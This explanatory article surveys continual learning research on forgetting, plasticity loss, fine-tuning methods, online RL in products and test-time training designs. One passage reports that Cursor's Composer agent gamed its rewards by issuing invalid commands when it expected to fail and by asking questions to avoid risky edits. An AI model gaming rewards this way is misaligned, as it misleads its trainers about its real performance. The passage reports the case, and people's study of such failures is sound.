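Richard Sutton, a co-author of the study, shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning. He draws a much broader conclusion from results like these. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview from August 2026, he says that nobody used to need the term "continual learning", because "all learning is continual". On this view, the separate training phase is what needs justifying.

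The main argument for this is the big world hypothesis, which Javed, a former student of Sutton's, presented in a 2023 talk summarised in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023). It holds that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent couldn't represent the best way to behave even with unlimited data. It must rely on approximations, which may stop working well when circumstances change.

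The two-weight model can show this too. Add a task C, with input (0, 1) and target 1. Task B needs w1 = 0 and task C needs w2 = 1, but then the prediction for task A is 1 instead of 2. No pair of weights solves all three tasks, so replay cannot find one. If the tasks come in long stretches, the model does best by refitting to the current task, and some forgetting is then a sensible use of its limited capacity.

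*The World Is Bigger!* treats the agent as part of its environment, so even a bigger model would be limited relative to that environment. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much a fixed model loses in practice, because a model far too small to represent the world can still be large enough to edit a magazine for a year.

An experiment by Dohare and colleagues fits the hypothesis well. A network with five hidden units had to predict the output of one with 100, while the inputs slowly changed. The smaller network could never match the larger one, so it could only keep adjusting to the current inputs. Over 3 million examples, its errors first fell and then rose with all six common unit types the researchers tried. In a big world, standard networks may therefore need to keep learning for longer than they can.

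In July 2026, Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. Sutton left the start-up Keen Technologies to do so, calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient", as The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) reports. The company aims to build a trillion-weight agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. The agent would learn from each moment of experience as it happens, without storing or replaying it. Sutton and Dohare's older slides, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, call replay stores an acknowledgement that deep learning doesn't work for continual learning.

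Oak Lab's first research post is about how to decide which weights to credit for a prediction. Ordinary gradient descent spreads each correction over every weight whose input was active. In the two-weight example, the solution (0, 2) uses only the second input, but training on task A raised both weights equally. Task B then had to undo the change to w1. Sutton's algorithm IDBD gives each weight its own learning rate and adjusts that rate through experience. If the first input had been mostly noise in earlier data, IDBD would barely have moved w1 during task A. The weights would have gone almost directly to (0, 2), and task B would have done almost no damage. In Sutton and Javed's tests, a new version of IDBD for neural networks found the real pattern in noisy data, while ordinary gradient descent fit the noise.

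Sutton also said in the interview that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The *Nature* study doesn't show this, because its tests either covered only the latest task or kept training on the old material so that forgetting would not affect the results. But the ideas might well extend to forgetting, since an algorithm that can identify useful units can protect them as well as reset the others. Lecture slides from the University of Alberta describe a 2024 method of this kind, by Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood, that protects the more useful weights from change and adds random noise to the less useful ones. This is similar to elastic weight consolidation, but it also recovers unused capacity.

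### What researchers have tested in language models

Nobody has yet shown that such a cure works in a large language model. Replay, which Sutton and Javed want to do without, has better support, with successful tests on models of up to 10 billion weights. Pretraining may also reduce forgetting before any remedy is applied. French's review cites an experiment in which catastrophic interference disappeared after a network had trained on random samples from a field with a lot of regular structure. New examples then resembled what the network already knew, so they required smaller changes. Language has plenty of such structure, though a firm's private habits may have less.

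The best evidence on loss of plasticity comes from *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), a study from the AI company Zyphra. The researchers trained eight language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly it learned.

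At first, practice in other languages helped most of the models with Vietnamese. Eventually every model got worse at learning it. The two smallest declined from the first cycle on, whereas a model with 83 million weights declined only after the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula to the point where the decline begins:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

P is the number of weights, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks the model can train on before the problem appears. Doubling P multiplies T by about 1.77, so making a model larger delays the problem, but with diminishing returns. The formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with a billion weights, and about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion.

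By this estimate, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 passed the point of decline during its original training on 15 trillion tokens. The largest version, with 405 billion weights, would need more than 250 trillion tokens to reach that point. The second figure comes from applying the formula to a model over a thousand times larger than any in the experiment, so it could be badly wrong. The measured effects were also small. Before its decline, the largest model in the experiment had improved its score on Vietnamese by only slightly more than 1.5%.

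Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of language weren't the whole cause. The 27-million-weight model took 475 billion tokens of mixed training to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at the first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time. Replay may therefore protect old knowledge without keeping a model able to learn indefinitely.

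This hasn't held AI companies back much so far, partly because they can discard an old network and train a new one from scratch. A model that learned on the job for years wouldn't have that option. Hernandez-Garcia, who also worked on the *Nature* study, and his colleagues suggest resetting little-used units in language models, but they didn't test this. The warning signs inside their models were inconsistent. In one model, more than 95% of the units in a single layer had become nearly inactive. The 12-million-weight model declined most severely but showed no steady rise in such units, so resets might do little for a model like that.

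Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also discuss a 2026 method by Cho and others that aims to prevent both forgetting and plasticity loss. The tests used language models with more than a billion weights but covered only eight tasks. In the photograph experiments, plasticity loss became severe over hundreds or thousands of tasks, so it may not appear at all in a series of eight.

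## Can a language model be taught new things by changing its weights after release?

Fine-tuning can teach a released model a new fact, and with good training examples the model can both recite the fact and use it. Retaining the fact is much harder, because later updates change weights that what the model learned earlier depends on. Retraining the model from scratch each time would avoid this, but Chen and colleagues point out that it costs far too much to do often. Researchers have therefore looked for small updates that do less damage to what the model has already learned.

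### Twenty invented facts

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues taught twenty facts to Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion weights, and checked how well it retained the earlier ones. The researchers work at Baseten, which sells model training and serving. They made up the facts so that the model couldn't already know them. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a LoRA correction, merged it into the model's weights and moved on to the next.

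They compared two kinds of training data. One repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. The other had 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in some everyday situation and contrasts with what people normally believe. The test questions were new to the model and came in five types:

| Type | Question about Zorvathine | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
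| Recall | When does it change from solid to liquid? | When it is colder than −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What does it do below −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How could someone turn a solid piece into liquid? | By cooling it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Could a Zorvathine flask hold liquid nitrogen? | No, the cold would melt the flask |
| Counterfactual | How does its reaction to cold differ from an ordinary metal's? | It melts |

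The researchers graded each answer strictly and leniently. An answer to the flask question that only states that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C passes the lenient test but fails the strict one, because it doesn't say what happens to the flask. When the model was taught one fact by repetition, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so it could often state the fact without being able to use it. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Training on the repeated statement eight times longer didn't help. But training on 24 different recall and paraphrase examples cut the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, although none of the examples included a consequence of the fact.

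After training on all twenty facts, the model correctly answered 1% of strictly graded questions about the first nineteen when each fact had been taught by repeating a statement, and 46% when each had been taught with varied examples. These figures exclude the counterfactual questions. With a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

O'Neill and colleagues then tested whether a model's retention of a fact depends on how it learned that fact or on how it learned later ones. They taught the model one fact and then ten more, using either repeated statements or varied examples at each stage, and did this for 24 different first facts. When the later facts were taught by repetition, the model answered 9.0% of questions about a first fact it had learned by repetition and 7.8% about one it had learned from varied examples. When the later facts were taught with varied examples,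 the figures were 47.8% and 44.2%. Using varied examples for the first fact gave it no clear protection, but using them for the later facts raised retention by about 38 percentage points. A magazine that carefully trained its house style into a chatbot could still lose it after a week of poorly taught updates about staff changes.

Variety may not be the whole explanation, because training on one sentence 24 times moves the weights further overall than training on 24 different ones, and the experiment didn't control for this. The researchers also tried keeping successive updates from overlapping, an idea similar to Orthogonal Gradient Descent. This cut the overlap by more than half, but accuracy on the application and composition questions was 46.7% with the method and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to establish an improvement.

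Forgotten facts also left traces in the model's probabilities. The researchers tracked the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a standard statement of each fact. In the 54 cases where the model had learned a fact by repetition and later failed every question about it, a median of 69% of the original rise in this logarithm remained. If teaching a fact had made its statement a million times more probable, for example, the statement would still be about 14,000 times more probable than before teaching. More than two thirds of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from facts taught later. The old fact may still be in the weights while newer ones appear in the answers instead, which would fit the older finding that networks sometimes relearn forgotten material very quickly. However, O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that the facts could be recovered, and they tracked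 only one statement for each.

Even the better kind of training made the model considerably worse at other tasks. After it was trained on varied examples of twenty facts, which a new employee might learn in a morning, its score on 100 unrelated questions testing mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

### Staying close to the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer a more general explanation of why some updates cause less forgetting. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Both methods could reach similar scores on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning made the model substantially worse at unrelated tests, while reinforcement learning left it almost as good at them as before.

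The difference comes from the source of the training answers. Suppose a chatbot has to replace "utilise" with any plainer word. At first it chooses "use" 60% of the time and "employ" 20%, and leaves "utilise" unchanged the other 20%. In reinforcement learning, the model tries its own answers, and training rewards both plain words equally. In the simplest case, this removes the wrong answer and scales up the others in proportion, so "use" rises to 75% and "employ" to 25%. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy the examples it is given. If the editor who wrote them always chose "employ", the model moves towards using "employ" every time.

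Both versions now solve the task perfectly, but they differ in how far they have moved from the original model. A standard measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all answers of: new probability × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

Reinforcement learning: 0.75 × ln(0.75 ÷ 0.60) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 0.22

Supervised fine-tuning: 1 × ln(1 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 1.61

Shenfeld and his co-authors proved that, under simplified conditions, reinforcement learning settles on the correct solution with the smallest divergence from the original model. To test whether this divergence predicts forgetting, they trained a small network to recognise digits and clothing, then trained it further on digits alone, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for an even one. The divergence on the digits accounted for 93% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing,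 or 96% with the old and new probabilities swapped in the calculation. The change in the weights, scaled by importance much as in elastic weight consolidation, accounted for only 58%. In the language models, the swapped version accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, though the measurements were noisier.

Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct digit labels were closest to the network's original outputs, and used those for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that the distance from the original outputs matters more than the training method, at least in the small network. They don't know why a larger change in outputs on a new task harms performance on unrelated ones, and they didn't test the largest models.

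Reinforcement learning needs a reward, though, and an editor who wants to teach a chatbot usually has only examples of good work. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses such examples to train a model on its own answers. In this form of distillation, the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher receives a question and an example of a good answer, while the student receives only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities at each token toward the teacher's.

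This works only if the example makes the teacher much better without changing its general behavior. On a tool-use test, a model with 7 billion weights chose the right tool 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time with an example. The teacher diverged from the original model by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning.

The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters from 2025, which happened after its original training. It then got 89% of direct questions fully right, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers, and 9% after training on the articles alone. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. In another test, the model learned chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn and kept each skill. With supervised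 fine-tuning, it began to lose each skill as soon as training on the next one started.

SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on how well a model learns from its context. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a 3-billion-weight model but seven points better in one with 14 billion. Some forgetting remained, and the student occasionally began an answer with "Based on the text" when it had been given no text. A follow-up, *iSDFT* (2026), points out that the original method treats the teacher's answer as the complete target, which favours new learning over old. Its version lets the developer set how far the student moves towards that target. According to the theoretical analysis in *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning differ little when there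 is only one task to learn, so single-task tests may miss self-distillation's main advantage.

The twenty-fact experiment partly supports this research. After the student trained on its own answers, the model answered 27% or 31% of the questions about earlier facts correctly, depending on the version of the loss, compared with 13% after it trained on the teacher's answers. But supervised fine-tuning on varied examples did better still, at 46%. This may be because a 4-billion-weight model is too small to teach itself well, or because the teacher was the current model and so had any damage caused by training on earlier facts. It is still unclear whether SDFT can handle hundreds of small lessons as well as it handled three large ones.

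### Changing only a few memory slots

Another approach limits which weights an update can change. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model with a memory layer, a bank of a million slots of trainable numbers. The model reads only a tiny fraction of the slots for each token, so different facts can largely occupy different slots. Teaching it that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* is called Vienna required changing only 25 slots.

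Some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, however, and fine-tuning every slot that a new fact uses still caused forgetting. The researchers therefore gave each slot a score, using a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score = share of the new text's reads that use the slot × ln((1,000 + 1) ÷ (background batches that use the slot + 1))

The background batches are 1,000 samples of ordinary training text. A slot that all of them use scores ln(1,001 ÷ 1,001) = 0, however heavily it is used for the new fact. If only nine use a slot, the formula multiplies its share by ln(1,001 ÷ 10), or about 4.6. Training then updates the 500 highest-scoring slots and leaves all other weights unchanged.

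Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, to a model with 1.3 billion weights. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89% when training could change all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with the sparse method. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two.

This method originally required a model built with a memory layer, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models that have already finished pretraining. It reports minimal forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning badly damaged the models' mathematical reasoning. Both studies teach the models facts, which a search could also supply, and the case that the method can teach skills is weaker. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026), a position piece, argues that sparse updates suit knowledge that comes in separate pieces,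 but that networks generalise by reusing the same features in many contexts. A few memory slots could well hold the news that a magazine has ended its print edition, but improving a model's sense of which jokes to keep would probably change a great many.

### A model that writes its own training examples

The varied examples in the twenty-fact experiment came from another, much stronger model. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write its own. In the inner loop of their system, SEAL, the model reads a passage, writes a list of things that follow from it and trains on the result with LoRA. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the model writes five lists for each passage, and further training makes it more likely to write lists like the one that led to the highest score on these questions.

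SEAL used a model with 7 billion weights, which answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training on the passage. Training on the passage alone raised this to only 33.5%. Adding the model's own lists raised the score to 39.7%, and two rounds of practice at writing them raised it to 47.0%. Lists by GPT-4.1, a stronger model from OpenAI that hadn't practised, gave 46.3%. The gain therefore came largely from rewriting the material, and practice made the weaker model slightly better at this than GPT-4.1.

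In a second test, a model with 1 billion weights had to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. It chose how to rotate, flip or otherwise vary the examples, and what settings to use when training on them. After practice, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct solution, up from 20%. But the researchers used only eight test puzzles, which they picked because the model could solve them with the right settings. With the best settings designed by people, the model solved all eight.

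SEAL had several limitations. When the model learned passages one after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually declined, because the reward didn't depend on those scores. Practice was also slow, because judging each list took 30 to 45 seconds of fine-tuning and testing a model. Two rounds with 50 passages and five lists per passage require 500 of these tests, or about four to six hours if they run one at a time. Every passage also had to come with questions and correct answers, which a firm's emails and meeting notes don't have. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions too while it can still see the passage, but they haven't tested this.

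### Products that retrain on their users' reactions

Users of Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, provide a test of every suggestion they see. They either accept it with a key press or they don't. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company turns these reactions into rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

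0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This kind of training needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can compute the next step. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which provides plenty of data.

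The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

Composer, the coding agent that Cursor retrains in a similar way, also learned to exploit its rewards, as Jackson and colleagues reported in March 2026. At first, Cursor threw away examples in which the agent called a tool with an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty. Later, it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

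Cursor updates Tab and Composer often, but they are shared models that don't learn separately for each user. A programmer who triggers 1,000 Tab requests a day supplies only one in 400,000 of the reactions, though she benefits from what the model learns from everyone else. Cursor said in March that it was exploring versions of Composer for individual organisations. A version for one person would need its own weights, which would make it more expensive to run, and would have to learn from far fewer examples.

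*CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"), a research prototype from June 2026, shows that learning from few examples is possible for at least one task (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026). It runs behind an ordinary chat interface, stores conversations with a score for each, and keeps training a LoRA adapter on them while the model is in use. In the test, a model with 8 billion weights had to follow complicated rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker changed its approach as the first model improved.

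After training on 100 of these scenarios with a form of self-distillation, the model obeyed the rules 75.2% of the time, up from 27.2% before training. With earlier examples in its prompt instead, it obeyed them only 24.1% of the time. Replay was important because it let the system use each conversation for many updates. With a simpler reinforcement learning method, keeping conversations available for longer improved performance up to 25 updates, but at 50 training became unstable. A single firm could easily supply 100 conversations, but it would find it harder to supply the automatic check that scored every response in this experiment, since most office work has no such check.

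### Is continual learning solved for specialised tasks?

Baseten claims that continual learning is "essentially solved" for specialised tasks, meaning those with a fixed format and a limited range of outputs, such as summarising documents or extracting data from forms. Companies already collect examples of this work, and modern tools make repeated fine-tuning easy. Baseten also argues that ten rounds of training on 100,000 examples each differ little in practice from one round on a million. If the work changes, the company can train the model again.

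Baseten has a commercial interest in this view. The piece predicts that thousands and eventually millions of specialised models will do most of the useful work, and the company is building the systems to serve and update them. Still, the claim seems about right for a narrow task with plenty of feedback. Tab, which belongs to another company, is a good example. A firm that keeps its old examples and retrains on everything never has to solve forgetting, and it may not care if a model that reads invoices gets worse at unrelated tasks.

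The claim is weaker when the work changes from one round to the next. Ten rounds should have much the same effect as one if they contain similar examples, but not if the first covers chemistry and the second medicine. In the SDFT experiments, models lost skills when ordinary fine-tuning moved between subjects in this way. Composer's broken commands also show that people need to watch what the feedback rewards when updates are automatic.

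Baseten doesn't say that the broader problem is solved. A model that worked like an employee would face tasks nobody could list in advance, and might have to follow an instruction for years after hearing it once. O'Neill, who co-wrote the piece, studied a small part of this problem five months later in the twenty-fact experiment. Baseten argues that continual learning gets harder the more a model knows, and that people cope by specialising, since a surgeon doesn't also know tax law and fluid dynamics. But a surgeon can speak, drive and cook, and she can learn her hospital's new booking system without getting worse at surgery.

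## Can a model be designed to learn while it runs?

Fine-tuning a released model is separate from using it, because somebody has to collect examples, run the training and install the new weights. In test-time training, some of a model's weights change while it processes its input. Several such models handle long texts better than ordinary models of the same size, but most of them lose what they learned when the text ends.

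*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) gives two reasons for having a model learn while it runs. Each person's brain learns from that person's own life, whereas a model that a company keeps retraining is still the same for all its users at any given moment. People also don't divide their lives into training and testing. Someone commuting to work, for example, is also practicing for the next day's commute.

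The first version, in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019), worked on photographs. As *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the model practised on each picture before classifying it, by predicting how far the picture had been rotated. This exercise needs no human labels, and it made the model more accurate on corrupted images. But the method was slow, because the standard version made ten updates for each picture.

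### A memory that learns from surprise

In an ordinary transformer, the attention layers store two lists of numbers for every token in the context, a key that works like an index entry and a value that holds the content. For each new token, the model compares a query with all the stored keys. This gives it excellent recall, but the computation per token grows with the length of the text.

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, limit attention to a short stretch of text and add a small neural network of fixed size, the memory module, which stores older material in its own weights. The three work at Google. For each token x, fixed weights produce a key k and a value v. The memory M should return the value when it receives the key, so its loss is the squared error:

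ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The simplest way to store the pair is one step of gradient descent, with step size θ:

M_t = M_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

Behrouz and his co-authors call the gradient ∇ℓ "surprise". It is large when the memory's answer is far from the value, so unexpected material changes the memory most. They took the idea from research on people, who remember surprising events better.

Suppose the memory is a single number that multiplies the key. It starts at 0, θ is 0.25, and the text keeps presenting a pair with key 1 and value 2. The gradient is then 2 × (memory − 2):

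| Time the pair appears | Memory before | Gradient | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −4 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Third | 1.5 | −1 | 1.75 |

The surprise halves each time, and the memory approaches the right value of 2. If the model queries the memory with key 1 after the second appearance, it gets back 1.5, and the query doesn't change the memory.

The full version adds momentum and a forgetting gate:

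S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

S is the change to the memory, and η sets how much of the previous change carries over. This carry-over, called momentum, keeps the memory changing for longer, which helps because surprise can fade quickly after an important event even though what follows still matters. With η = 0.5, the second change in the example is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, which moves the memory from 1 to 2. Momentum can also make the memory overshoot. At the third appearance there is no surprise left, but half of the last change carries over and moves the memory to 2.5.

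The forgetting gate α ranges from 0, which keeps all of the old memory, to 1, which clears it. At α = 0.2, a memory of 1.5 shrinks to 1.2 before the new change is added. The model calculates θ, η and α separately for each token, using weights from its ordinary training, so it can learn to clear its memory when the subject changes.

The Titans models had between 170 million and 760 million weights. On eight tests of language and common sense, the best of the largest versions averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.6% for an ordinary transformer of the same size and 51.4% for the strongest rival design. In another test, the models had to find a short item hidden in 16,000 tokens of other text. The best version succeeded 95.2% of the time, while three rivals that also compress older text, including an earlier form of test-time training, scored zero. Without the forgetting gate, the memory module's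 accuracy on long texts fell from 92.7% to 85.6%.

Google published no code with the paper and left several details of the design open. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) therefore built their own small version for *Titans Revisited*. In a test of film recommendations, the memory raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, but an established model without such a memory scored slightly higher. They then froze everything except the memory, which they kept training on news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training slowly lowered it.

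Di Nepi and colleagues suspect that the fixed weights that produce keys and values no longer suited the changing memory. Their texts were at most 512 tokens long, so their results are weak evidence about larger versions. Still, a memory that helps a model use the beginning of an article may not improve its understanding of news in general. *Decision Titan* (2026) has since extended the design beyond text to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of past behaviour.

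### Hope: parts that learn at different speeds

Titans has one part that changes as it reads and another that never changes after training. In November 2025, Google presented Hope, a model whose parts update at a range of speeds. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), the paper that describes Hope, points out that an ordinary transformer combines two extremes. Its attention layers adapt to every token, while its feed-forward layers, which hold much of its knowledge, stay fixed. Hope instead has a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals.

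Suppose a model has three blocks: the first updates every 512 tokens, the second every 2,048 and the third every 8,192. While the model reads 16,384 tokens, the first block changes 32 times, the second 8 times and the third twice. Each update is a step of gradient descent that uses the sum of the gradients since that block's last update.

The slow blocks are meant to limit forgetting. If new material overwrites something in a fast block, a slower one may still hold it, much as the brain's slow learning system can hold what the fast one has lost. Hope also has a version of the Titans memory that adjusts how it forms its keys and values as it reads, which might avoid the mismatch that Di Nepi and colleagues suspected.

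Behrouz and colleagues trained two versions of Hope from scratch, with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. The larger version averaged 58.0% on tests of language and common sense, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for an ordinary transformer. But the transformer was better at retrieving exact details, scoring 67.3% to Hope's 41.9% on one test of extracting information from documents.

Other experiments come closer to continual learning. The researchers converted existing Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion weights by giving their feed-forward blocks different update rates and training them on another 15 billion tokens. These models had to sort text into a growing set of categories, such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers. They were more accurate than ordinary models using in-context learning, and did better than models trained with elastic weight consolidation.

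The researchers also gave models material on Manchu and Kalamang and asked them to translate both languages into English. An ordinary model did far worse when it learned one language after the other than when it learned each separately. Hope with three extra memory levels learned them one after the other and almost matched the ordinary model's results from learning them separately. Learning to translate is much more like learning a new skill than finding a hidden word is, so this is probably the best evidence for the design. But two languages are a very short series, and Behrouz and colleagues say that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved".

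### Continuing pretraining on the text being read

The Titans memory learns to match keys with values, which is only indirectly related to writing good text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses the ordinary pretraining task instead. The model predicts each token of the text it is reading, and about every 1,000 tokens it takes a gradient descent step using the average gradient over those tokens.

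Attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens or so, and the changing weights have to store any information from earlier tokens. Only the last quarter of the network's blocks change, because updating more of them takes more computation and helped little more in tests. To protect earlier knowledge, each of these blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed.

Doing this to a model with ordinary pretraining barely helped in a small test. The researchers therefore trained the starting weights in two loops, somewhat like SEAL's. In the inner loop, the model updates itself as it reads a training text. The outer loop then adjusts the starting weights to improve the predictions the model makes as it reads and updates. This requires calculating gradients of gradients, which made training 3.4 times slower than usual on texts of 8,000 tokens.

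On texts of 128,000 tokens, a version of the model with 3 billion weights predicted the next token slightly better than a transformer with full attention and processed the text 2.7 times as fast. Part of its lead in prediction did not come from learning while reading, since it was already ahead in the first 1,000 tokens, before its first update. Tandon and colleagues think this is because its starting weights only have to suit the beginning of a text, while an ordinary model's weights have to suit all of it.

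The model was very poor at recalling details. When the researchers hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens, a model with full attention found it 99% of the time, while the new model found it 6% of the time. The new model's attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, about 6% of such a text, so it probably found the passkey only when it was among them. A transformer with the same short attention and no test-time training scored 7%. Tandon and colleagues expected this kind of loss, and compare the model to a student who remembers the ideas from an old lecture but not the lecturer's first word. A model like this might pick up a novelist's tone over 400 pages but miss a change in a character's eye colour.

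### Adding test-time training to existing models

Most of these designs require expensive training from scratch. In *In-Place Test-Time Training*, Feng, Luo and colleagues at ByteDance and Peking University (2026) avoid this by reusing weights that a model already has. A typical feed-forward block contains three grids of weights. The researchers keep the first two fixed and update the third after every 512 to 1,024 tokens.

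Feng and colleagues also changed what the memory stores. Suppose a document contains the words "printer Harlow" and later repeats "printer". Earlier methods mostly trained the memory to reproduce the current token, so at "printer" it would store "printer". They train it on the tokens that come next, so it stores "Harlow", which the model can use when "printer" appears again. They proved that, under simplified conditions, this makes the right next token more likely and leaves the others almost unchanged.

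To test the method, they gave two copies of a model with 4 billion weights the same further training on about 35 billion tokens, with the changing weights in only one copy. On a set of long-text tests, that copy scored 78.7% against the other's 74.3% at a length of 64,000 tokens, and 77.0% against 74.8% at 128,000. At 4,000 tokens, it scored half a point lower than the other copy. Larger models also improved at 64,000 tokens, by 2.1 points with 8 billion weights and 2.7 points with 14 billion.

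### A trained component for each text

A Cartridge is a small set of trained keys and values that a model uses in place of a long text. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues developed it to save memory (*Cartridges*, 2025). A Llama model with 70 billion weights needs 84 gigabytes just to hold the keys and values for a text of 128,000 tokens. A Cartridge replaces them with a much smaller set, and the model's own weights stay fixed.

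At first the researchers trained the Cartridge to predict the text. It could then reproduce the text almost perfectly but handled other questions badly, much like the model that learned invented facts from repeated statements. They got better results by having the model read a piece of the text, write a question about it and answer the question. They then trained the Cartridge by distillation, using a teacher copy of the model that saw the piece and a student copy that had only the Cartridge.

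On average, the method matched the quality of putting the whole text in the context while using 38.6 times less memory. It also worked on a Kalamang textbook of 484,000 tokens, almost four times as long as the model's context window. The model can also use two Cartridges together without further training. It could answer questions that needed both Pepsi's annual report and the chipmaker AMD's when given a Cartridge for each.

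Storing a text this way did little harm to the model's other knowledge. As the researchers made the Cartridge larger, the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 54.7% to 54.3%. When they used LoRA instead, it fell to 45.3%. But training a Cartridge for a model with 8 billion weights takes about 30 minutes on eight high-end chips, so the method is better suited to a manual that hundreds of employees consult than to a conversation that changes by the minute.

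### Do these designs amount to continual learning?

Tandon and colleagues describe reading a long text as a continual learning problem, and Feng and colleagues call their method a step towards continual learning. Both descriptions are reasonable because the models adapt to a stream of new material. But what happens after the stream ends matters more to someone who wants a chatbot to improve over months of work.

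| Design | What it changes | What happens afterwards | Largest model tested (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titans | Memory module | Lost with the context | 760 million |
| Hope | Blocks with different update rates | Slow blocks could last, but no test over separate sessions | 8 billion (converted) |
| End-to-end | A quarter of the feed-forward blocks | Starts afresh with each text | 3 billion |
| In-place | One grid in feed-forward blocks | Resets at the end of each document | 14 billion |
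| Cartridges | Added keys and values | Operator can save and reuse them | 8 billion |

Behrouz and colleagues classify test-time training as a kind of in-context learning, because what the model learns is lost when the context ends. If a user mentions in March that her magazine has ended its print edition, a model of this kind will have lost that information when she starts a new conversation in April, as an ordinary chatbot would.

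Saving the changed weights would be fairly easy. In a version of Tandon and colleagues' model with 760 million weights, 88 million change, which would take about 176 megabytes per user at two bytes each. Keeping those weights useful over hundreds of sessions would be harder, since they could be subject to the same forgetting and loss of plasticity as any other network. Tandon and colleagues cite one encouraging result from robotics, in which a controller learned from a video of its workspace and improved much more when nobody reset it. But a robot's workspace changes little from one moment to the next, while a user may switch from a contract to a poem.

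Cartridges last, but the model doesn't make them while it runs. Someone has to choose the text and run the training, then train a new Cartridge if the magazine revises its style guide.

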